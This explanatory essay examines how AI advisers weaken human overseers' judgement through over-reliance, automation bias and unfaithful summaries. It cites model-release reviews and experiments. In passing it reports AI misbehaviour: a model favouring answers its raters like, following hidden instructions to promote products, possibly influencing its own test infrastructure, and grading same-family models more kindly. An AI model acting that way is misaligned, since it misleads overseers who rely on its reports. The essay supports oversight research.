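# How AI Advice Can Impair the Judgement of Human Overseers, and What Protects It

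## How overseers come to depend on AI advice

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what AI systems do and keep the power to correct or stop them. AI developers depend on it when they decide whether a new model is safe to release, and software companies depend on it when someone has to approve a change to their code. Overseers increasingly work from material that another AI system has prepared, such as a summary of test results or a list of faults with a recommendation. Many of them could not keep up without this help. But it also lets AI systems influence the judgement that should constrain them, and that judgement can get worse without the overseer noticing.

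An *overseer* is a person whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. A *principal* is the person on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it follows. One person often fills both roles. An *adviser* is an AI system that gives recommendations, summaries or arguments to a person who decides. *Independent judgement* is the ability to reach, and give reasons for, a conclusion that the adviser's output did not determine in advance. Overseers can exercise it while working with others, and can still agree with the advice after checking it against the evidence. An overseer who would have approved any recommendation has not exercised it, even if the recommendation was right.

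### The reviewer and the test report

Suppose a company has trained a new AI system and wants to sell it. A second AI system has run the tests, examined the records of how the new system behaved, and written a sixty-page report that recommends release. One employee, the reviewer, has to approve or refuse the release by Friday. The reviewer is the overseer here, and the system that wrote the report is the adviser. But the adviser's principal is the product team, which wrote its instructions and would like the release approved. The reviewer is therefore relying on an adviser that works for someone else.

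The scene is fictional, but most of its parts exist. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, specialist teams at the company tested it for dangerous capabilities and summarised their findings in a report. Another internal team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safety standard the release required. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, that staff also used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation and to analyse results under time pressure.

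By June 2026, Anthropic was using one AI model to review its assessment of another. Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the alignment section of Claude Sonnet 5's system card, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos Preview reported no material misrepresentation, though it judged the public wording gentler in one place than the internal version. Its first review had also flagged that the section omitted two regressions in how Sonnet 5 handles suicidal users. The review was revised after a person discussed the section's intended scope with Mythos Preview, since the company had historically excluded that subject from the section. The exclusion may be reasonable, but what the model counted as a gap depended partly on what the people it was advising told it.

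Two months later Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model took 24 minutes and disclosed a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing a report on Claude models. It made three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supports. Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair but published the report anyway, so whatever else went wrong, it did not defer to the model's advice.

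The human decision at the end is sometimes more than a formality. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the fictional reviewer's work comes just before the last.

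### From evidence to decision

The reviewer's decision comes after several earlier steps, and problems can enter at each one. The first step is gathering raw evidence, which includes test scores, logs, and transcripts of the new system at work. For Sonnet 5, the automated part of this evidence came from about 2,900 sessions in which an investigator model probed Sonnet 5 in simulated scenarios and a judge model scored the results on several dozen dimensions. If the tests miss something, or if an AI system has altered the code that runs them, the evidence is flawed before anyone summarizes it, and even the most careful reader of the report will not find the flaw. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on a later Anthropic system card, treats this as a blind spot that no automated audit can fix, since one AI system asks the questions and another grades the answers. The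 commentary also lists giving better grades to Claude models among that later model's regressions.

Overseers also rely on AI to summarise what they review. To review Sonnet 5's training, Anthropic sampled several tens of thousands of transcripts and had other Claude models summarise them, then summarise the summaries. If a finding is left out of an early summary, it can't be recovered in a later one.

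The adviser then builds a recommendation from the summary, and the choice and order of arguments begin to matter. The same forty results can support "release" or "release after two more weeks of testing", depending on which ones the report presents first.

When deciding, a reviewer who is short of time may follow the recommendation with little thought. Following wrong advice is called *over-reliance*, and researchers have several ways to measure it. A reviewer can instead examine the reasoning. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of an Anthropic risk report which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Its reviewers, who had access to some non-public material, concluded in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim, and they gave their reasons.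 This is independent judgement in the sense defined above, whether or not METR turns out to be right.

The last link is feedback, which can reach both the reviewer and the adviser's developers. The reviewer sees what happens after an approved system is released, but can't learn this way whether a refusal was sound, because refused systems are never released. The developers may treat approved reports as good examples and train the adviser on them. A single mistake can then persist, because the reviewer's habits and the adviser's next report both build on it.

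### More than people can read

Overseers rely on AI advisers mostly because there is too much evidence for them to read themselves. Even the finished documents are long. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the system card for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary devoted to reading that card, acknowledges skipping parts of it.

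The best data on what happens when output grows faster than reviewers can handle come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured output using 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that normally goes to reviewers before it is added to the product. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI's contribution to that increase is less certain because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools. The researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and the full 2.09.

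Total volume grew 3.1-fold over the same period while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the volume per reviewer roughly doubled. The company made up the difference mainly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
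| human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed thus rose from 11% to 32%, while the total number of changes tripled. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month both before and during this increase, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Most of the extra work seems to have gone without careful review because people had a fixed amount of attention, not because they grew careless.

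Yet code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier ones fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who took up AI. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but pull requests of all kinds rose about 1.8-fold. Developers were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old human review had added little, so AI reviewers could replace it without much loss. Or the harm may be slow to appear, because a revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and undo that change instead of patching around it. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts. They claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality,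 which seems right.

One finding suggests that reviewers weren't simply rubber-stamping AI-written changes. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. But the study has no data on the reviewers' reasons. Someone who approves without commenting may have read every line and found no fault, or may have stopped after seeing that the AI reviewer raised no objection, and that difference is crucial for oversight. A company can also usually undo a bad code change easily, whereas releasing a model with dangerous capabilities may be irreversible, so flat revert rates offer little reassurance to the reviewer with the sixty-page report.

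This was a single firm, keen on AI and with no cap on its tool budget, but other firms face the same pressure. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push in the same direction everywhere, since firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that hand over control. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement. The software company fits it in one respect, because its target counted merged changes and so captured the speed-up but not the decline in human review.

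### More than people can judge

Some evidence has flaws that only a specialist can see, however much time the reviewer has. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a Claude model pick the most relevant papers on a question and write a review of them. The result looked competent at first, but only someone who knew the field could see its faults, and fixing them required reading the papers. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers used to treat clear writing as a rough sign of clear thinking, because a polished manuscript took months of effort. Anyone can now produce polished writing without that effort, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing about the tests from how well a test report is written.

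Formal thresholds let a reviewer compare a score with a cut-off without understanding much biology, but they are becoming less useful. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance for easily ruling out a dangerous level of research ability, and the company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

So the reviewer needs help from something that knows more, and AI advice is often good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. An overseer who ignored AI advice on principle would miss these correct points. Anthropic likewise found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

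Consulting several AI advisers helps less than one might hope. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of another Anthropic assessment, raises a similar concern about safety tests. Most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may only have reflected a shared assumption.

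### What advice can damage

The simplest case is a wrong decision. For example, a report leaves out a test showing that a system leaks confidential data, and the reviewer approves the system. The consequences may be serious, but the reviewer's judgement is unchanged, and they could do better with the next report.

A change in a reviewer's beliefs or values carries over to later cases. After a year of reports that treat some type of failure as noise, the reviewer may treat it as noise too, even when no adviser is involved. Or the reviewer may slowly come to care more about launch dates than about the people a bad release would hurt. *Value corruption* is a change of this sort that the person would reject on careful, uninfluenced reflection. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that most thinking about AI safety does not allow for it. The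 paper observes that the usual diagrams of human control show human evaluation as an input with no causes of its own, as though nothing an AI system did could alter what people want.

Advice can also weaken an overseer's skills while every decision is still correct. A reviewer who has not read a raw transcript in months may no longer be able to understand one. An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is a single remark, and it describes losing track of one's own work more than losing a skill, but neither loss would show up in error rates until the adviser failed.

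Long exchanges with a system that keeps agreeing may also harm mental health, by feeding a delusion or deepening distress. Someone who works with an AI adviser all day has many long exchanges. Anthropic's audit measures "encouragement of user delusion", meaning extreme flattery that accompanies a broader break from reality.

Each of these harms can result from honest error, training that rewards approval, or deliberate manipulation. An honest error is a mistake that isn't biased in any particular direction. For example, in its first review of the Sonnet 5 assessment, Mythos Preview flagged that the text included too little about leaks of confidential information, but after checking further, it concluded that such leaks had not become more common overall.

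Training that rewards approval biases a model's mistakes towards what its raters like. Developers train models partly on ratings from people or other models, and this reinforces whatever rates highly, whether or not it is true. In one transcript from Sonnet 5's training, the model weighed a rigorous answer, which was huge, against a small, tidy one that the question-setter probably had in mind. It gave the tidy one, calling it "the SAFEST bet". An adviser with that habit, writing for people who like clean reports, will tend to produce clean reports, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Mitelut and colleagues argue further that a system built to satisfy people's preferences can succeed by changing those preferences. They support this with simulations in which truthful, non-coercive recommendations still narrowed simulated people's choices. The simulations involved no human subjects, so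 they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

Deliberate manipulation means choosing output to bring about a particular decision, by means the reviewer would object to. A person may instruct the system to do this. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 somewhat more likely than its predecessor to follow hidden instructions to promote a product or a political position to users, though such behaviour remained rare. The system may also have an aim of its own. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model helping to debug its own tests could influence the infrastructure that measures it. It judged this risk small for Opus 4.6, in which it found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

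A reviewer may be unable to tell whether an adviser made an honest mistake, learned a bias from seeking approval, or is being manipulative, because all three can produce a report that omits a failed test. They call for different checks. A second adviser will often catch an honest mistake if it does not share the first one's blind spots. If both advisers learned from the same kind of approval, the second will probably have the same bias. A manipulative adviser that knows about the check can write its report to pass it.

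## Over-trust and wrong advice

Many bad decisions happen when an adviser makes an honest mistake, with no attempt to manipulate, and an overseer who trusts it too much follows the advice. *Over-trust* is an attitude that can lead to the behaviour called *over-reliance*, but either can occur without the other. A reviewer with a deadline may distrust a report and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else. Researchers therefore learn more from watching what people do with advice than from asking how much they trust it.

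### How people weigh advice

Psychologists usually study advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, sees some advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, the *weight of advice* measures how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the reviewer guesses that a new AI system has 20 serious faults, the adviser reports 10, and the reviewer settles on 13. The weight of advice is (13 − 20) / (10 − 20), or 0.7, because the reviewer moved 70% of the way towards the adviser's number. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the initial guess.

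In the older experiments, most of which used human advisers, people moved too little towards the advice. If two people are equally accurate, averaging their answers usually beats either answer alone because some of their errors cancel out, so the advice should get a weight of about 0.5. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser who seemed poor, 37% towards one they knew little about, and 48% towards one who seemed good.

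AI advice can carry more weight than this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people in a forecasting experiment gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* describes experiments in which people estimated the size of a crowd in a photograph. As the task got harder, they relied more on advice labelled as an algorithm's than on advice labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people.

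These averages hide a lot of variation, since many people either keep their own answer or copy the adviser's instead of blending the two. A mean weight of 0.5 can come from a group in which half keep their answer and half copy. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model, blending isn't possible.

The weight of advice also doesn't account for whether the advice was correct. To account for that, researchers need questions with known answers and two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. Both are necessary because someone who rejects every recommendation has an over-reliance rate of 0% but an under-reliance rate of 100%.

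Even these definitions vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half classed every decision by whether the person's final answer matched the advice and whether the advice was right. Most of the others counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice, because someone who agreed from the start may not have relied on it. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, so the results are a weak guide to how a trained overseer would behave.

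### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own observation or contrary evidence. Concern about it began in aviation. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation changed the pilot's job from flying the aircraft to monitoring a system and stepping in when it failed. People who only monitor tend to lose track of the situation, so they may not step in when they should.

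Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. Fingerprint examiners make similar errors when software ranks possible matches for them. They too often accept wrong candidates at the top of the list and dismiss correct ones further down. A code reviewer who approves a change because an AI reviewer flagged no problems risks an error of omission.

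Pearson and colleagues suggest that conversational AI makes the problem worse. People hesitate and rephrase when they are unsure, and listeners use these signs to judge how much to trust what they say. AI output often lacks such signs, so a guess can look the same as an established fact.

### What people do with wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on every puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way.

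People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it, so the wrong advice probably did more harm to the people who read it than the 14-point drop suggests.

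Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator for one step while still thinking about the rest. They also treat it as broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether.

The results fit that description but don't establish it. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, so some of the people who gave it would have done so without the chatbot. Others may have thought about the puzzle and reasonably decided that a well-known chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy, and their results support this. Access to the chatbot raised scores by about 25 points when it was right and lowered them by about 14 when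 it was wrong. If people treated other advisers the same way, an adviser would raise their scores overall as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

In a further experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Under that limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. In another experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42.3% of it, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither money nor feedback. They also rejected less of the right advice, 7.8% instead of 12.4%, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

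Access to AI advice can lead people to answer questions when they should admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the AI model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. Across all the groups that had no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Those with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

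Financial incentives helped only a little. In another of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining, so answering made sense only if they were at least 50% sure. With AI available, these participants declined 2% of the time and were right 17% of the time, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question. Without AI, they declined 21% of the time and lost about 1 cent per question. When the advice appeared without people asking for it, and no money was at stake, "I don't know" answers also fell, from 35% to 1%.

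Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong so that nobody could explain the result as sensible delegation. The advice clearly did harm, but participants could not know how bad the adviser was. They may have expected an AI system to know about films, and stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right.

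Mistaken expectations seem to explain part of over-reliance. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to work out which of three contestants in an old television game show was telling the truth, then offered them guesses from an AI adviser that was right only 20% of the time. People did worse with the adviser than they had on their own, unless they knew how often it was right. Shaw and Nave's feedback experiment is evidence against this explanation, because participants saw the chatbot's answers fail and still followed more than half of its wrong advice. However, they had only a handful of puzzles to learn from.

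People can also resist wrong advice fairly well. Pearson and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half made by AI, each with a label saying which it was. Half of the labels were wrong. Some participants believed that the labels came from AI, and others that they came from people. Those who believed they came from AI agreed, on average, with 30.5 of the 40 correct labels and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones, so they rejected about 55% of the wrong advice. One likely reason is that the researchers had picked faces that most people can classify without help, whereas many people who consult a chatbot about a puzzle are presumably stuck.

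The supposed source of the labels made no significant difference. On average, the human group agreed with 46.9 of the 80 labels and the AI group with 48.4. Pearson and colleagues still suggest that AI advice may be especially likely to create bias, because people with more favourable attitudes to AI did worse in the AI group, while trust in other people had no such effect in the human group. This is weak evidence for that, since the two groups did about equally well overall.

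The participants also described their own behaviour inaccurately. Those who said they had always used the labels agreed with only 49.7 of the 80 on average. An organisation therefore can't find out how much its overseers rely on AI just by asking them.

### Confidence and missing steps

Wrong advice tends to make people more sure of themselves, which makes it more harmful, since an unsure overseer might ask a colleague. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and it didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found a larger gap. When no money was at stake, people rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 with AI advice and 29.6 without it.

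Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied a task closer to an overseer's work, in which the advice was good but incomplete. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. The researchers secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans. In the second of two experiments, they randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without this advice. People who saw the advice produced more complete plans, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5% for those who planned without it. But they supplied fewer of the removed steps, 17.9% compared with 24.7%.

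The advice therefore improved the plans while making people less likely to notice what was missing. It also raised their confidence in the AI and, slightly, in themselves, though the effect on self-confidence was only just statistically significant and didn't carry over to a later event that everyone planned alone. The result about missing steps matters more for the reviewer with the sixty-page report. Starting from a blank page, that reviewer might ask whether anyone had tested for leaks of confidential data, but may not think to ask after reading a long and competent list of tests.

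### When overriding the adviser helps

Whether overseers should reject advice more often depends on how good the adviser is and how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Simple algebra gives the exact condition.

Let *p* be the probability that the adviser is right, *c* the share of its wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects, and *f* the share of its right recommendations that the overseer rejects. Then *c* is 1 minus the over-reliance rate, and *f* is the under-reliance rate. Assume there are only two options, so rejecting the advice means choosing the other one.

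An overseer who always follows the advice is right with probability *p*. An overseer who checks it is right when the adviser is right and the overseer accepts, which has probability *p*(1 − *f*), and when the adviser is wrong and the overseer catches the mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)*c*. Checking gives more correct decisions when

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c* > *p*

which simplifies to

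*f* < *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If an adviser is right 90% of the time, 1,000 recommendations contain 100 mistakes, and an overseer who catches half of all mistakes catches 50. To do better than accepting every recommendation, the overseer must wrongly reject fewer than 50 of the 900 right ones, or 5.6%. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the overseer catches 5 of 10 mistakes, so the limit falls to 5 of the 990 right recommendations, or 0.5%. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is 0.05%.

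Rearranging the same condition gives the adviser's break-even accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *f*). When the adviser is more accurate than this, people would do better to follow every recommendation. The experiments on puzzles and faces measured both rates, so we can calculate the break-even point.

| Task | Wrong advice rejected (*c*) | Right advice rejected (*f*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, in the laboratory | 20.2% | 7.3% | 73% at most |
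| Puzzles, online | 20.0% | 12.4% | 62% at most |
| Puzzles, online, with pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 84% at most |
| Faces with AI labels | 55% | 24% | 70% |

The puzzle figures are upper limits because the puzzles had more than two possible answers, so someone who rejected a wrong answer may have replaced it with another wrong one. The two rates would also change with a different adviser, since people who knew it was nearly always right would presumably reject less of its advice. Even so, none of these groups comes close to being able to improve on an adviser that is right 99% of the time.

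This is a problem for human oversight of very capable systems. As the system improves, an overseer who relies on general good sense will at some point start to make the system's decisions worse, even if the overseer is as careful and clever as before. This happens because there are more correct recommendations to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to catch.

In at least one experiment, a face-matching study described by Pearson and colleagues, people helped by a simulated facial recognition system did worse than the system alone because they overturned its correct answers and let its mistakes stand.

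*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that general practitioners gave an evidence-based algorithm an average weight of 0.54, among the highest in the research on advice, but ignored it completely in 29% of their responses. The algorithm's advice was generally sound, so the study is more informative about under-reliance than about whether doctors would catch a dangerous error.

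### Where human checks still pay

Mistakes often differ in how much harm they do, and an adviser's average accuracy often doesn't apply to the decision at hand. Both facts weaken the case for deferring to the adviser.

The condition can also account for errors that do unequal harm. If accepting a wrong recommendation does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the limit on *f* becomes *k* times as high. With an adviser that is right 99% of the time and an overseer who catches half of its mistakes, the limit was 0.5%. If a wrong release would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, the limit rises to about 50%. The reviewer could then refuse nearly half of all sound releases and still do more good than harm. The company might not tolerate that many delays, but the example shows that accuracy alone is the wrong standard for irreversible decisions.

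The two-option assumption also leaves out a third option, delay. A reviewer can ask for two more weeks of testing without knowing that the adviser is wrong. This makes the results of Marcoccia and colleagues more worrying, because a reviewer who has stopped saying "I don't know" has given up the safest way to disagree.

Average accuracy can also mislead, because an adviser that is excellent in general may be unreliable on particular kinds of question. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their film questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models often got the other details right, but all three failed when asked which vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a question anyone with the film in front of them could have answered.

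People would be good at catching such mistakes if they looked. On an easy question, an overseer can have a *c* close to 100% and an *f* close to zero, so checking is worthwhile even when the adviser is very accurate. The danger is that overseers won't check, because a reviewer who has watched an adviser solve problems that neither they nor their colleagues could solve has little reason to suspect that it has misread a simple chart. Most people would instead focus on the hard questions, where they can add least.

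The adviser's purpose matters too. The reviewer's adviser works for the product team, so it could be right about 99% of routine test results and wrong about the one that would stop the release. In the formula, *p* should be its accuracy on results that would stop the release, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

### Approving what agents do

An AI agent takes actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, and may ask a person to approve them first. People are more cautious about letting an AI act for them than about asking its advice, at least in principle. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for various hypothetical tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of their choices when they would only be consulting the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

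But declining to use an agent is different from refusing one of its requests once work is under way. Human review failed to keep up with the growing number of code changes at the software company He and colleagues studied, which gives some idea of what happens in the second case. Neither study measured how often people approve an action that turns out to be harmful, so the over-reliance rate for this kind of work remains uncertain.

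There are reasons to expect it to be high. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone approving an agent's action usually sees the proposal first and never records their own view, so there is no way to tell whether they would have chosen the same action unprompted. The experiment in which advice appeared automatically is closer to this situation, and people in it almost stopped admitting that they didn't know.

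An agent that is usually right also produces long runs of harmless requests, and a person who has approved 200 of them probably reads the next one less carefully. But some requests have much higher stakes than others. Wrongly refusing to let an agent rename a file or delete a customer's records wastes a few seconds, while a wrongly approved deletion may be impossible to undo. By the cost-adjusted condition, even an overseer who often refuses sound requests can be worth having for the deletions. Checking every renamed file mostly uses up attention the overseer needs for them.

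## Unfaithful summaries

Checking advice only works if the evidence against it is somewhere the overseer will look. The reviewer with the sixty-page report is reading the adviser's summary of a much larger record, so they are mostly checking the recommendation against facts the adviser chose. A *faithful summary* leads its reader to the conclusions the full material would support, so a summary can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

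The simplest way for a summary to mislead is by omission. "The system refused 97% of harmful requests" may be true, but the reviewer would want to know that nearly all the failures involved instructions for making poisons. An adviser can also over-generalise, by writing that the system protects confidential data when the tests covered only customer records in English. It can change the emphasis by giving a page to speed and half a sentence to a data leak. It can drop uncertainty, so that "the leak may have come from a faulty test" becomes "the leak came from a faulty test". Order matters too, because a reviewer who learns of the leak on page 2 will read the rest of the report differently from one who learns of it on page 55.

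People also write summaries like this. Mythos Preview identified gentler public wording in Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5. That wording changed the emphasis, so a search for false statements would have missed it.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

Researchers often test a summary's *factual consistency* by splitting it into separate claims and counting how many the source supports. Unsupported claims are called hallucinations. AI summaries do well by this standard. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the observations behind the view that language models have largely solved summarisation: people tend to prefer their summaries to human-written ones, AI judges score them higher, and they contain fewer hallucinations. The paper questions this view, partly because AI judges can favour whichever text they see first, or text that resembles their own.

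Checking only the claims in a summary also can't detect a missing finding, because there is no claim to check. The evaluator has to list the source's important points instead and count how many appear in the summary. Somebody must judge which points are important, and that depends on what the reader is deciding. A summary that omits the data leak can be faithful for an engineer deciding how many servers to buy but unfaithful for a reviewer deciding on release.

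Evaluators can catch some unfaithful summaries with a checklist. The one in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" and so overstates a conclusion. The most direct test is to give one group the full material and another the summary, then compare their decisions. This takes a lot of work because someone has to read the full material, and it is much easier to do with product reviews than with safety evidence.

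### Two serious findings in forty

Suppose a test log contains 40 findings, 2 of them serious, and the adviser's summary keeps 8. If the adviser picked those 8 at random, it would leave out 32. The first serious finding would be among the 32 with probability 32/40, and the second would then join it with probability 31/39. The chance that both are missing is

(32 × 31) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.64

Random choice is a fair benchmark for an adviser that can't identify which findings matter to the reviewer. An adviser that can identify serious findings will do much better than this benchmark, and one that tends to select reassuring results will do worse.

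The reviewer can respond by opening some of the original findings. If they open 5 at random, they have about a 24% chance of seeing at least one serious finding [1 − (35 × 34)/(40 × 39)].

| Findings opened at random | Chance of meeting at least one serious finding | Chance of meeting both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 27 | 90% | 45% |
| 38 | 99.9% | 90% |

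To have a 90% chance of seeing even one, the reviewer would have had to read 27 findings, about two-thirds of the log, so the summary would have saved little reading.

Targeted checks can do better than random ones. Suppose the reviewer knows that serious problems in similar systems usually involve confidential data, and 10 of the 40 findings concern it. If both serious findings are among those 10, opening 5 of them gives a 78% chance of seeing at least one, but if neither is, the chance is zero. Under these assumptions, targeting beats random checking as long as the reviewer picks the right group more than about 30% of the time. An experienced reviewer should manage that for familiar kinds of failure, but perhaps not for a new kind.

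The reviewer also has to know where to look without relying on the summary. If the adviser grouped the findings and put the leak under "formatting", the reviewer's targeted check would miss it. Reading the summary first may also make the reviewer less likely to notice what it leaves out. In planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw a good but incomplete plan supplied fewer of the missing steps than people who started without a plan.

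### Broader and more certain than the source

Scientific papers are useful for studying unfaithful summaries because scientists usually qualify their claims with care. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for conclusions that dropped the group or quantity a result applied to, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but the model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

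Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. So did 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of those abstracts, 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the number to 87 for DeepSeek and 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but lowered it to 24 for Claude.

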